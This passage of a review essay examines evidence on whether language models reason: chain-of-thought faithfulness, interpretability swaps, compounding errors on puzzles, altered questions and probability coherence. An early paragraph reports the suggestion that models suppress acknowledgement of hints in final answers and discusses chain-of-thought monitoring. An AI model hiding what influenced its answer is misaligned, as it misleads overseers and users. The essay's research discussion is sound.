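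The rates vary a lot between studies. Using similar cues, Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described their influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Part of the variation comes from the scoring. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, because whether a passing mention counts as an acknowledgement is a judgement call.

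Young also reports that a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers, and suggests that the models suppress what they recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are summaries that leave out most of the thinking. A change of answer is also imperfect evidence that the hint influenced the model, because when the hint is correct, the model may switch to the right option after solving the problem on the second attempt.

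### Necessary steps that don't tell the whole story

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may still have produced the answer. The hint may have led the model to write an argument for answer B, which then led it to choose B. In that case, deleting the argument would change the answer, but reading it wouldn't reveal why the model started arguing for B.

Written steps clearly help with multi-hop questions, since GPT-4o could answer far more of the SOCRATES questions with them than without. Pan and colleagues provide some evidence of how they help, describing attention heads that attend to earlier results in the model's own text and carry them forward, for example using "Step 4" to produce "Step 5".

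In October 2026, Li, Shi and Li measured how far models defer to steps they have already written (*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*). They edited the documents for HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions so that the answer changed, for example by giving the comedian Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace. After a model had written its chain of thought from the edited documents, they restored the originals and asked for a final answer, with the outdated chain still in the prompt.

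The result depended on where the chain appeared. When it was part of the model's own thinking, after the documents, the open model gpt-oss-20b followed the documents in 24% of the HotpotQA conflicts. When a new request presented the same chain as user text before the documents, it followed them in 78%. When the chain and the documents agreed, removing the chain lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both arrangements, so a test that only deleted the chain would have shown no difference between them.

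A model can benefit from its written steps without having to follow them. In two of the three models compared, the order in which the documents and the chain appeared accounted for most of the gap.

For two Qwen3 models, the last line of the reasoning chain alone worked nearly as well as the whole chain, so the experiment mainly tests whether a model repeats a conclusion, not whether it follows the argument. The earlier lines may still have been needed to produce the last one. Across four Qwen3 models, replacing the correct answer in a chain with a wrong one turned 40–64% of right answers into wrong ones, even though the models still had the documents.

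Incomplete reasoning can also be useful to someone monitoring a model. Young cites work arguing that a chain of thought can reveal unsafe behaviour without mirroring the internal computation, as long as the two tend to be correlated. That standard is sensible for monitoring but too low for a test of reasoning, which must check whether the steps led to this particular answer.

### Reading out a bridge entity

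When a model answers without writing anything, researchers can look for the bridge entity in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer outputs for each token. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for John Lennon in this way while models completed the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Their method, Patchscopes, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and copy the hidden state at "Imagine" from one layer.
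2. Run the model on another text, which briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Replace the hidden state at "x" with the copy and let the model continue.

If the model now writes about John Lennon, the copied state contained information about him. Repeating this test at each layer shows where the information first becomes readable. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 8 on average, and the final answer around layer 17.

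Finding the bridge entity doesn't prove that the model used it. In Llama 2 13B, the method found it in 49% of the cases that the model answered correctly and 48% of those that the model got wrong despite knowing both facts. The method may also miss a bridge entity that is present in a form it can't read.

Biran's group suspected that models often identify the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could retrieve the second fact. To test this, they copied the hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions that models had answered incorrectly, at least one such copy produced the right answer. This supports their explanation, but the figure is an upper limit because they tried many combinations of layers and counted a question as corrected if any of them worked.

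### Swapping Texas for California

Patching shows more directly whether a model uses an intermediate result. The experimenter replaces one internal state with another while leaving the prompt unchanged, then checks whether the answer changes to match.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million features, which are units that often respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. In this approximation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

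They then suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, which weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Next, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they activated those features in the original sentence and suppressed the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. The model must have used the state to choose the capital, as reasoning requires when it is defined by process. But the researchers also found a shortcut alongside the two-step path. A model can reason and match a pattern on the same question, so it may be a mistake to ask which of the two it did.

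The case is persuasive partly because it is so clear-cut, but the researchers warn that it isn't typical. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those they uncovered only a small fraction of the mechanism.

### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

A controlled experiment from August 2026 offers an explanation for the two-hop failures in the previous section. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. For 95% of the facts, the training data also included two-hop questions that combined them with others. The model saw the other 5% only as single facts. The researchers then tested new combinations of practised and unpractised facts:

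| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | 100% | 100% |
| unpractised | practised | improves late in training | 97% |
| practised | unpractised | near chance | 97% |
| unpractised | unpractised | near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model could handle an unfamiliar first hop but not an unfamiliar second one. The researchers traced the first hop by patching, replacing the hidden state for a bridge entity in one question with the state for the same entity from an unrelated fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer stayed correct, which means the model had come to represent the entity in the same way wherever it appeared. Accuracy on new combinations rose at about the same time.

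The second hop failed because of how the model had learned the single facts. When a question names Lennon and asks for his wife, the lower layers can retrieve Ono, and the upper layers only have to convert that result into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers first have to identify Lennon, so the upper layers have to retrieve his wife. They learn to do this only for facts that appeared as second hops in training. To test this explanation, the researchers trained only the upper layers to retrieve the remaining facts from hidden states, and accuracy on the failed combinations improved substantially.

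Looping removes the problem more neatly because it gives the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four. It helped less with natural-language facts from Wikidata, where the looped models reached 74–79% when only the second fact was unpractised and 62–66% when both were.

This explanation fits the earlier experiments with invented facts, but it seems to conflict with Zhang and Chen's finding that basic looping didn't help. The results may differ because their test entities had never appeared in any two-hop example, while here nearly every entity had, with only some of its facts held back. It is uncertain whether models thousands of times larger fail for the same reason.

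### Answers that appear too early

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that the order described so far, with hops running from lower layers to higher ones, breaks down in longer chains. The researchers applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops that the models answered correctly. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the end of the question around layer 4 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the starting point only between layers 5 and 6.

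If the model derived the answer strictly one hop at a time, the answer shouldn't have been available before the first intermediate result. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once and later layers select among them. On this view, an early answer is a kind of hunch. Their interventions suggest that such hunches matter more in weaker models and on longer chains. Hunches are hard to distinguish from shortcuts, since a model could also recall a likely answer from the wording of the last hop.

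The study found no inversion in two-hop questions, so it doesn't overturn the simpler results. But it makes it risky to assume that a model that answers a four-hop question has gone through four internal steps. Results from small models that rarely manage four hops may also generalize poorly to GPT-6 Astra.

### More than one set of neurons

Even when a swap or a deletion works, it can also be unclear what researchers have found. The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba", the bridge entity, instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. These results suggest that the model takes its second step in those 18 neurons, but they don't prove it.

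*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026) tested similar interventions on groups of 12 neurons in three small models. Yavuz took the neurons' activity from a first-hop question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is, and copied it into the model's run on the matching two-hop question. This made the models begin their answer with the bridge entity in 26 of 32 cases, while copying the activity of random neurons never changed the preferred answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the model's preference. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone.

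Changing a group of neurons can therefore be enough to change an answer even when other parts of the model help compute the same step. Yavuz didn't test the neurons Goodfire studied, and larger models may differ, but the result is a reason for caution about any diagram that assigns one step to one set of components.

Yavuz also found a flaw in a common control, which is to switch off random neurons for comparison. In a separate test about capital cities, switching off 12 neurons made a model much less sure of the right answer, while switching off random ones did not. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any of these questions, and they showed no sign of carrying information about a specific city. Swapping in a specific alternative, as Lindsey's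 group did with California, is better evidence than switching something off, because researchers can predict which new answer should appear.

### Internal evidence and the argument from success

Correct answers alone don't show that a model reasons, because nobody can list every shortcut that might have produced them. A successful swap makes such a list unnecessary for the item tested. If changing Texas to California inside the model changes its answer from Austin to Sacramento, the answer depended on the state, even if the testers overlooked some shortcuts.

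But each swap tests only one question, while a benchmark score covers hundreds. To support a claim about a general ability, researchers would have to draw questions at random, attempt the swap on each and report how often the answer changed as predicted. That is difficult while the methods work on only a minority of prompts. Each question may also need its own search for neurons, since the ones Yavuz found usually worked on rewordings of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions.

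A failed swap is much weaker evidence against reasoning than a successful one is for it. The experimenter may have changed the wrong components, or the model may have stored a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

A successful swap also doesn't show that the model reasons from true premises. A model that wrongly placed Dallas in Oklahoma might answer "Oklahoma City", and replacing Oklahoma with California could still produce "Sacramento". The model would have reached a wrong answer through a sound process, so researchers need to score the answers even when they can see the steps.

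## Longer chains and altered questions

Outsiders can test the leading commercial models by changing the question, even though they can't swap intermediate results inside them. If a model solves a puzzle by reasoning, it should also be able to solve a longer version, and one altered so that the familiar answer is wrong. These tests are easy to set up but harder to interpret, because the new version may be more difficult for reasons unrelated to pattern matching.

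### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, whatever happened before, and one mistake ruins the answer. Every step multiplies the chance of success by p, so over k steps the chance is p^k, the formula that MuSiQue's makers applied to chains of two to four hops. Over longer tasks, tiny differences in p matter enormously. 0.99^100 is about 0.37 and 0.999^100 is about 0.90, so a model that makes one error in a hundred steps fails most 100-step tasks, while one that makes one error in a thousand completes nine out of ten. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length at which the success rate falls to s:

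k = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999.

A solver that knows the right method but occasionally slips, like a person adding up a long column of figures, should therefore show a smooth fall in accuracy, so such a fall isn't evidence that the solver can't reason. A fall much steeper than p^k needs another explanation. The answer might be too long to write out, the error rate might rise in later steps, or the method might work only on small cases.

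### Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim of a sudden collapse comes from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be adjusted. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

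The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and used a program to check every move. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

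Part of this collapse is an effect of measuring difficulty in disks, since each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A solver that gets 99.8% of moves right, with independent errors, would produce these results:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% |
| 9 | 511 | 36% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | less than 0.1% |

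But a constant error rate can't explain all the results. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at around move 40. A solver that averaged one error every 40 moves would finish the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Claude also made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. The error rate per move seems to depend on the size of the puzzle.

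### Output limits and impossible items

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for at most 12 or 13 disks in Tower of Hanoi, and some models had cut their lists of moves short, one with the note "to avoid making this too long". The researchers had also marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution if the boat holds three people.

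Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because such programs are textbook examples that a model could recall.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and failed the Tower of Hanoi while well within the token limit. They also tested whether the random choice of tokens caused the failures. Without that randomness, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% before.

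Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, checked both complaints using Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid the output limit, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still struggled with about eight or more disks, so answer length can't have been the only problem.

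In River Crossing, by contrast, when tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini handled 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes almost 200 crossings. It also had little trouble with the two-seat puzzles, which the models in Apple's study had failed at three pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. A four-seat boat lets one pair stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, but a three-seat boat allows no such simple routine, and few sequences of moves are safe. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

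### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

Apple's researchers also gave the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, and performance didn't improve. They saw this as further evidence that the models' reasoning is limited. But if the models had failed because they couldn't find a plan, giving them one should have helped. The result fits better with the view of Sinha and colleagues that the models made mistakes in carrying out a plan they already had.

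To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or stored knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word and adds its number to a running total. When Qwen3-32B answered without written steps, it was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

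The errors weren't independent. When researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns of the conversation, models made more mistakes at turn 100, even though they were scored only on whether they added the new number correctly to the previous total, right or wrong. Very large models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models with thinking on didn't. For models that answer directly, p^k is therefore too optimistic, since each mistake makes the next one more likely.

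Written steps also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Without them, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. GPT-5 with thinking could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. However, addition is less demanding than the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add numbers in any order, while each move in the puzzle depends on the previous one.

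Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain how small errors could cause a sudden collapse. At each step of a long, repetitive task, a model has to attend to a few relevant tokens and ignore the rest. They suggest that it does this slightly imprecisely, that the errors build up with the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate and the number of directions in which the output can go wrong. With two directions, it simplifies to

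accuracy = 1 − e^(−(L/c)²)

where c is the length of the task and L is a length that depends on the model and the prompt. Accuracy is 98% at half of L, 63% at L and 22% at twice L. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at L would give about 80% and 40% at the other two lengths, a much gentler fall.

They tested the formula on eight tasks and three models, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong, and told the model exactly how to work out which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the decline. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they prescribed one method in the prompt, the formula fitted again.

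A good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, since a version of the formula that assumed uncorrelated errors fitted about as well. But the work establishes that an abrupt collapse isn't enough to show that a model lacks the right method.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a perfect solution to the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. At ten tokens per move, that is about ten million tokens, far too many for one answer, so the system must have divided the work. Individual models may still have difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine families of puzzles and reports limits that depend on complexity.

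### Changing the names, numbers and options

A longer puzzle mostly tests whether a model can keep applying a method. To find out whether the model has matched the question to a familiar one, testers change the content instead. In the lamp question, they could keep the method the same but replace the lamps with valves, change the 80% to 70%, or add that someone repainted the machine last year.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper by Apple researchers, tested language models on altered versions of school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The researchers turned the problems into templates and generated versions with new names and numbers. Scores varied from version to version and tended to fall when the numbers changed. They fell much further when the researchers added a fact that sounded relevant but wasn't, for example that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average.

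Those models are now several generations old, and the test had limits even then. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder. An irrelevant fact can mislead a sensible reader, because people who write questions rarely include information for no reason. A model that passes may also just be applying a good template.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* rewrote 100 multiple-choice exam questions to describe the main people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Across six models, accuracy fell by an average of 7 percentage points. The drop was nearly 20 points in law and ethics, but each subject had only about 17 questions. The accuracy of GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, did not fall. DeepSeek-R1 scored just 29% on the original questions, barely above chance, probably because of a scoring problem. An indirect description also adds a hop, so the new questions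 may have been harder.

Another change keeps the question but replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model can no longer look for the option it associates with the question and must instead reject all the others. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) tested 16 models this way, and accuracy dropped by 10% to 93%. Models trained to reason lost much less accuracy than others, but a model's size was a poor predictor of the drop. Translating the questions between English and Spanish made almost no difference.

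Several models scored below chance. A model that merely found elimination difficult could still guess, so something must have drawn these models towards the wrong options. Memory of the original questions can't be the only cause, because accuracy also fell on private exam questions, though less than on public ones. A model may have learned that "none of the others" is seldom right, or it may choose the closest available answer, as a student might in an exam. Testing people on the altered questions would help distinguish weak reasoning from a reasonable test-taking habit.

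### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did include people. One of its 30 riddles asks how a cowboy could ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. A model that matches the question to the famous riddle may still mention the horse.

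Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, and 100 people answered six questions each:

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick that the question didn't need. The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it. The models were more likely to solve the riddles they could reproduce closely, but less likely to answer the altered versions of those riddles correctly. This is good evidence that memory interfered. If the altered questions had merely been confusing, there would be little reason for the errors to follow what the models had memorised.

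The human results also counter much of the objection that the altered questions are unfair. The wording "How is this possible?" suggests a puzzle where there is none, but people coped with the same wording. Some items are still debatable. In one original question, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish. The obvious answer is that four people have one each, but three people could also have one each and leave one over. The researchers accepted alternative answers that made logical sense, and the pattern was the same under stricter marking.

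The comparison on genuine riddles is less fair because the researchers excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew but kept the models' answers, even when a model could recite the riddle.

The study's main limitation is that all the models were tested with thinking off. They gave one answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the study only tested first responses. The models still differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all the questions right and usually recognised when a riddle's trick had been removed. So not all language models fail this test, and written reasoning might reduce the errors further.

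### Unfamiliar chess positions

Chess allows researchers to vary familiarity without knowing a model's training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used 500 positions of each of three kinds. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of expert games. Less familiar ones came from ten random moves by each side, and the researchers discarded any that appeared in the database. For the least familiar, they scattered both kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board. The models had to suggest the strongest move. At their lowest reasoning settings, they made these shares of illegal moves:

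| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The researchers consider these errors their best evidence because the rules are the same in every position. Someone who has learned how a bishop moves should be able to move it correctly in an unusual position. On that view, the models had learned the rules less well than they had learned which moves go with familiar positions.

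Applying the same rules can still be harder on some boards. If the player to move is in check, for instance, most otherwise legal moves are forbidden, and scattering the pieces can create checks that seldom occur in an opening. The researchers had no human results for comparison. They also counted unreadable answers as illegal moves. Unreadable answers made up 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers and nearly half of its moves counted as illegal. The overall pattern still held when the researchers used a different notation.

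More reasoning helped GPT-5 considerably. The researchers scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped losses at 1,000 and counted illegal moves as 1,000. Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss from about 51 to 12 in familiar positions and from about 850 to 299 in positions with scattered pieces. A loss of 299 is still poor, equivalent to losing a bishop or knight with every move.

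Pleiss and colleagues infer that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the percentage improvement was smaller with scattered pieces (65% compared with 77%) even though the model used five times as many tokens. Their own results make this doubtful. The percentage improvement was largest, at 85%, in positions reached by random moves, which didn't appear in the database. The absolute improvement was largest with scattered pieces, so reasoning narrowed the absolute gap but didn't close it.

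### New machines and invented languages

Computer science students learn to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one letter at a time and accept or reject it. A typical exercise is to design a machine that accepts exactly those strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. A program can check the answer.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) collected 90 such exercises from public sources and created 180 new ones, 60 by hand and 120 from randomly generated machines. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question about the underlying concepts correctly and solved 84–90% of the public exercises. When asked directly, they solved only about 21–59% of the new ones. Different ways of prompting didn't eliminate the errors, and hints mostly fixed shallow ones.

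The researchers attribute the gap to memorisation, but the new exercises were also more complicated. One requires the fourth-to-last letter to be a and forbids "bb" anywhere before an a. Even without the second condition, moving from the third-to-last letter to the fourth-to-last doubles the size of the smallest possible machine from 8 states to 16. Each state needs one instruction for a and one for b. If a model got each instruction right 98% of the time, it would build the 8-state machine correctly in 72% of cases and the 16-state one in 52%. Compounding errors could therefore produce part of the gap even if the model had memorised nothing. New exercises with the same number of states and conditions as the public ones would be a better test.

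Tests with invented languages have produced evidence that language models reason. Suppose a model is given a description of a language in which questions repeat their first word at the end, so that "Where is the dog?" becomes "Where is the dog where?" Ordinary English has few sentences like this, so a model that writes them without having seen an example must be using the description rather than the usual patterns of English.

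Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used similar tasks in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. The title refers to a popular description of language models as systems that recombine text without access to its meaning. The researchers described fictional languages with rare or unknown features and gave no examples of correct output. In some tasks, models had to translate. Other tasks tested whether models changed how they treated related words when instructed to, or whether mentioning a feature in the prompt was enough to make it appear in the output. The researchers collected 50 answers per task from each of five model set-ups, including GPT-4o, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with thinking on and off.

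Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules by most models. The tasks were difficult and performance varied a lot between models, but some translations matched the answer key exactly. The results cover only some of the rules the researchers plan to test, and the researchers present the results as proof that models can form some abstractions, not that models reason in general.

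That modest claim is convincing, because word associations alone can't account for correct answers that go against them. The tasks are less effective at ruling out templates, because models have practised following instructions and rearranging words in training. The different results for chess and invented languages are also compatible. An abstract rule can guide a model's answer on one question while familiar patterns override it on another, so a few successes can prove that the ability exists even if many failures show that it is unreliable.

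### Problems nobody had solved

Researchers who alter a question can rarely be sure that nothing like it was in the training data. With open mathematical problems, such as the unit distance problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026, they can at least be sure that no solution had been published.

A celebrated success doesn't show how often models succeed, because failed attempts on other problems may go unreported. Results on a list of open problems chosen in advance would be better evidence, since nobody could select the examples afterwards.

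If a model solves an open problem, it can't have recalled a stored answer to that problem. Surface cues are also very unlikely to be the main explanation, since a proof has to be correct at every step, not just resemble other proofs. A single template that needs only new names and numbers is unlikely too, because mathematicians would probably have applied it already. Solving an open problem is much weaker evidence against another kind of pattern matching, generalising from similar cases, because a proof can adapt techniques from related problems, as many human proofs do.

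If a model got each step of a 500-step proof right 99% of the time and had no way of correcting mistakes, fewer than one attempt in a hundred would succeed. Systems that produce proofs this long must make errors much less often, find and repair them, or discard many failed attempts. Discarding failures works only when there is a reliable way to check the result. Someone who asks a model an everyday question usually sees only one attempt and may have no way to check it.

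## Measuring whether beliefs follow uncertain evidence

A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. If a model puts the chance of rain at 70% and the day stays dry, 70% may still have been the best estimate anyone could make that morning. Testers therefore score many probabilities together, check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, or invent problems for which they can calculate the right probability.

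### Coherence, calibration and updating

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. The chance of rain and the chance of no rain, for instance, must add up to 100%. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Updating is correct if new evidence changes a probability by the amount that Bayes' rule requires.

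A forecaster can pass one of these tests and fail another. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is coherent and perfectly calibrated but ignores the clouds. Someone who wrongly believes it rains there on 90% of days can update on the clouds as Bayes' rule requires and still predict far too much rain.

### One rejection and two

Suppose the lamp factory adjusts its machine so that it rejects 10% of good lamps instead of 20%. One lamp in ten is still faulty, and the machine still rejects 80% of faulty lamps. Out of 1,000 lamps, it now rejects 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 90 of the 900 good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a rejected lamp is faulty is now 80/170, or 47%.

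The factory then sends the rejected lamps through a second machine, which has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It rejects 64 of the 80 faulty lamps and 9 of the 90 good ones, so a lamp that fails both checks is faulty with probability 64/73, or 88%. The posterior from the first check is the prior for the second.

Neglecting the base rate, the 10% of lamps that are faulty, produces characteristic wrong answers:

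| Method | One rejection | Two rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 47% | 88% |
| Copying the detection rate | 80% | 80% |
| Assuming that half the lamps are faulty | 89% | 98% |

Asking for a probability after each check exposes mistakes that asking only after two rejections can miss. A model that neglects the base rate and ignores the second machine would answer 89% after two rejections, which is almost right because the two mistakes nearly cancel out.

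### Where the reference answer comes from

A tester needs a reference posterior to judge whether an update is wrong. In the lamp problem, the prompt gives all the information needed to calculate the posterior, so the reference is exact. Testers can also take the reference from real data, such as a measured frequency that the model has to estimate.

A third option is to use the model's own numbers. The tester asks for the model's prior and for how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, applies Bayes' rule to those answers, and compares the result with the model's stated posterior. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models give in to users' opinions, computes its reference from the model's stated priors. It treats "beliefs" as the probabilities a model gives when prompted, without assuming that they match anything inside the model.

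This standard measures whether a model's beliefs are consistent, not whether they are true. A model that thinks 20% of the lamps are faulty should move to 67% after one rejection, and it passes if it does, even though the right answer is 47%. If it moves only to 50%, it fails despite being closer to the right answer.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for models to take evidence into account. With some, the models' updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own probabilities. The researchers conclude that the models' picture of the world is wrong, which a test of consistency alone can't reveal.

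Two other studies used models' own beliefs to test whether the models follow Bayes' rule when they update. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable models, tested before any fine-tuning, update more consistently. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found large deviations from the rule, and models' beliefs were often less accurate after they received extra information. These findings are compatible, since a model can be more consistent than a smaller one and still deviate greatly from the rule.

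### Bets that expose incoherence

The most complete recent study of these questions, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026), tested coherence first, because a set of numbers that breaks the rules of probability can't be a posterior. It used Dutch books, which are combinations of bets that lose money whatever happens.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election. In a separate conversation, it gave a 55% chance that someone who is not a Democrat would win. If it bet at those odds, it would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a Democrat wins and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 otherwise. It would spend $1.05 and get back $1 whoever wins.

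The researchers also checked two other rules. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, but Gemini gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. Rewording a question also shouldn't change the answer, but Gemini put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, and at 10% when the question mentioned a death toll that would "reach four figures".

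Each rule had ten scenarios. When the questions came in separate conversations, the three models tested broke the rules more than half the time in almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions were in the same conversation, Gemini broke them in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of the 30.

The first result probably somewhat overstates the models' inconsistency. The study counted any discrepancy as a violation, and the models' answers were partly random. Some models might have given different answers to the same question asked twice, but the study doesn't report that comparison. One pair of "equivalent" questions also differs in meaning, since a court can block a policy temporarily without striking it down. Qwen2.5-32B gave 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down, which is coherent on that reading.

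The second result may overstate how consistent the model's beliefs are. A model that can see its earlier answer of 50% only has to subtract it from 100%. This shows that the model can apply the rule, but not that its estimate for the election is stable.

Coherence has improved in newer models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgements were often incoherent in the same systematic ways as people's. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 questions about the 2020 US election that people had answered in an earlier study. People's probabilities for an event and its opposite often didn't add up to 100%, while GPT-5's almost always did. GPT-5 still sometimes rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone.

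### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

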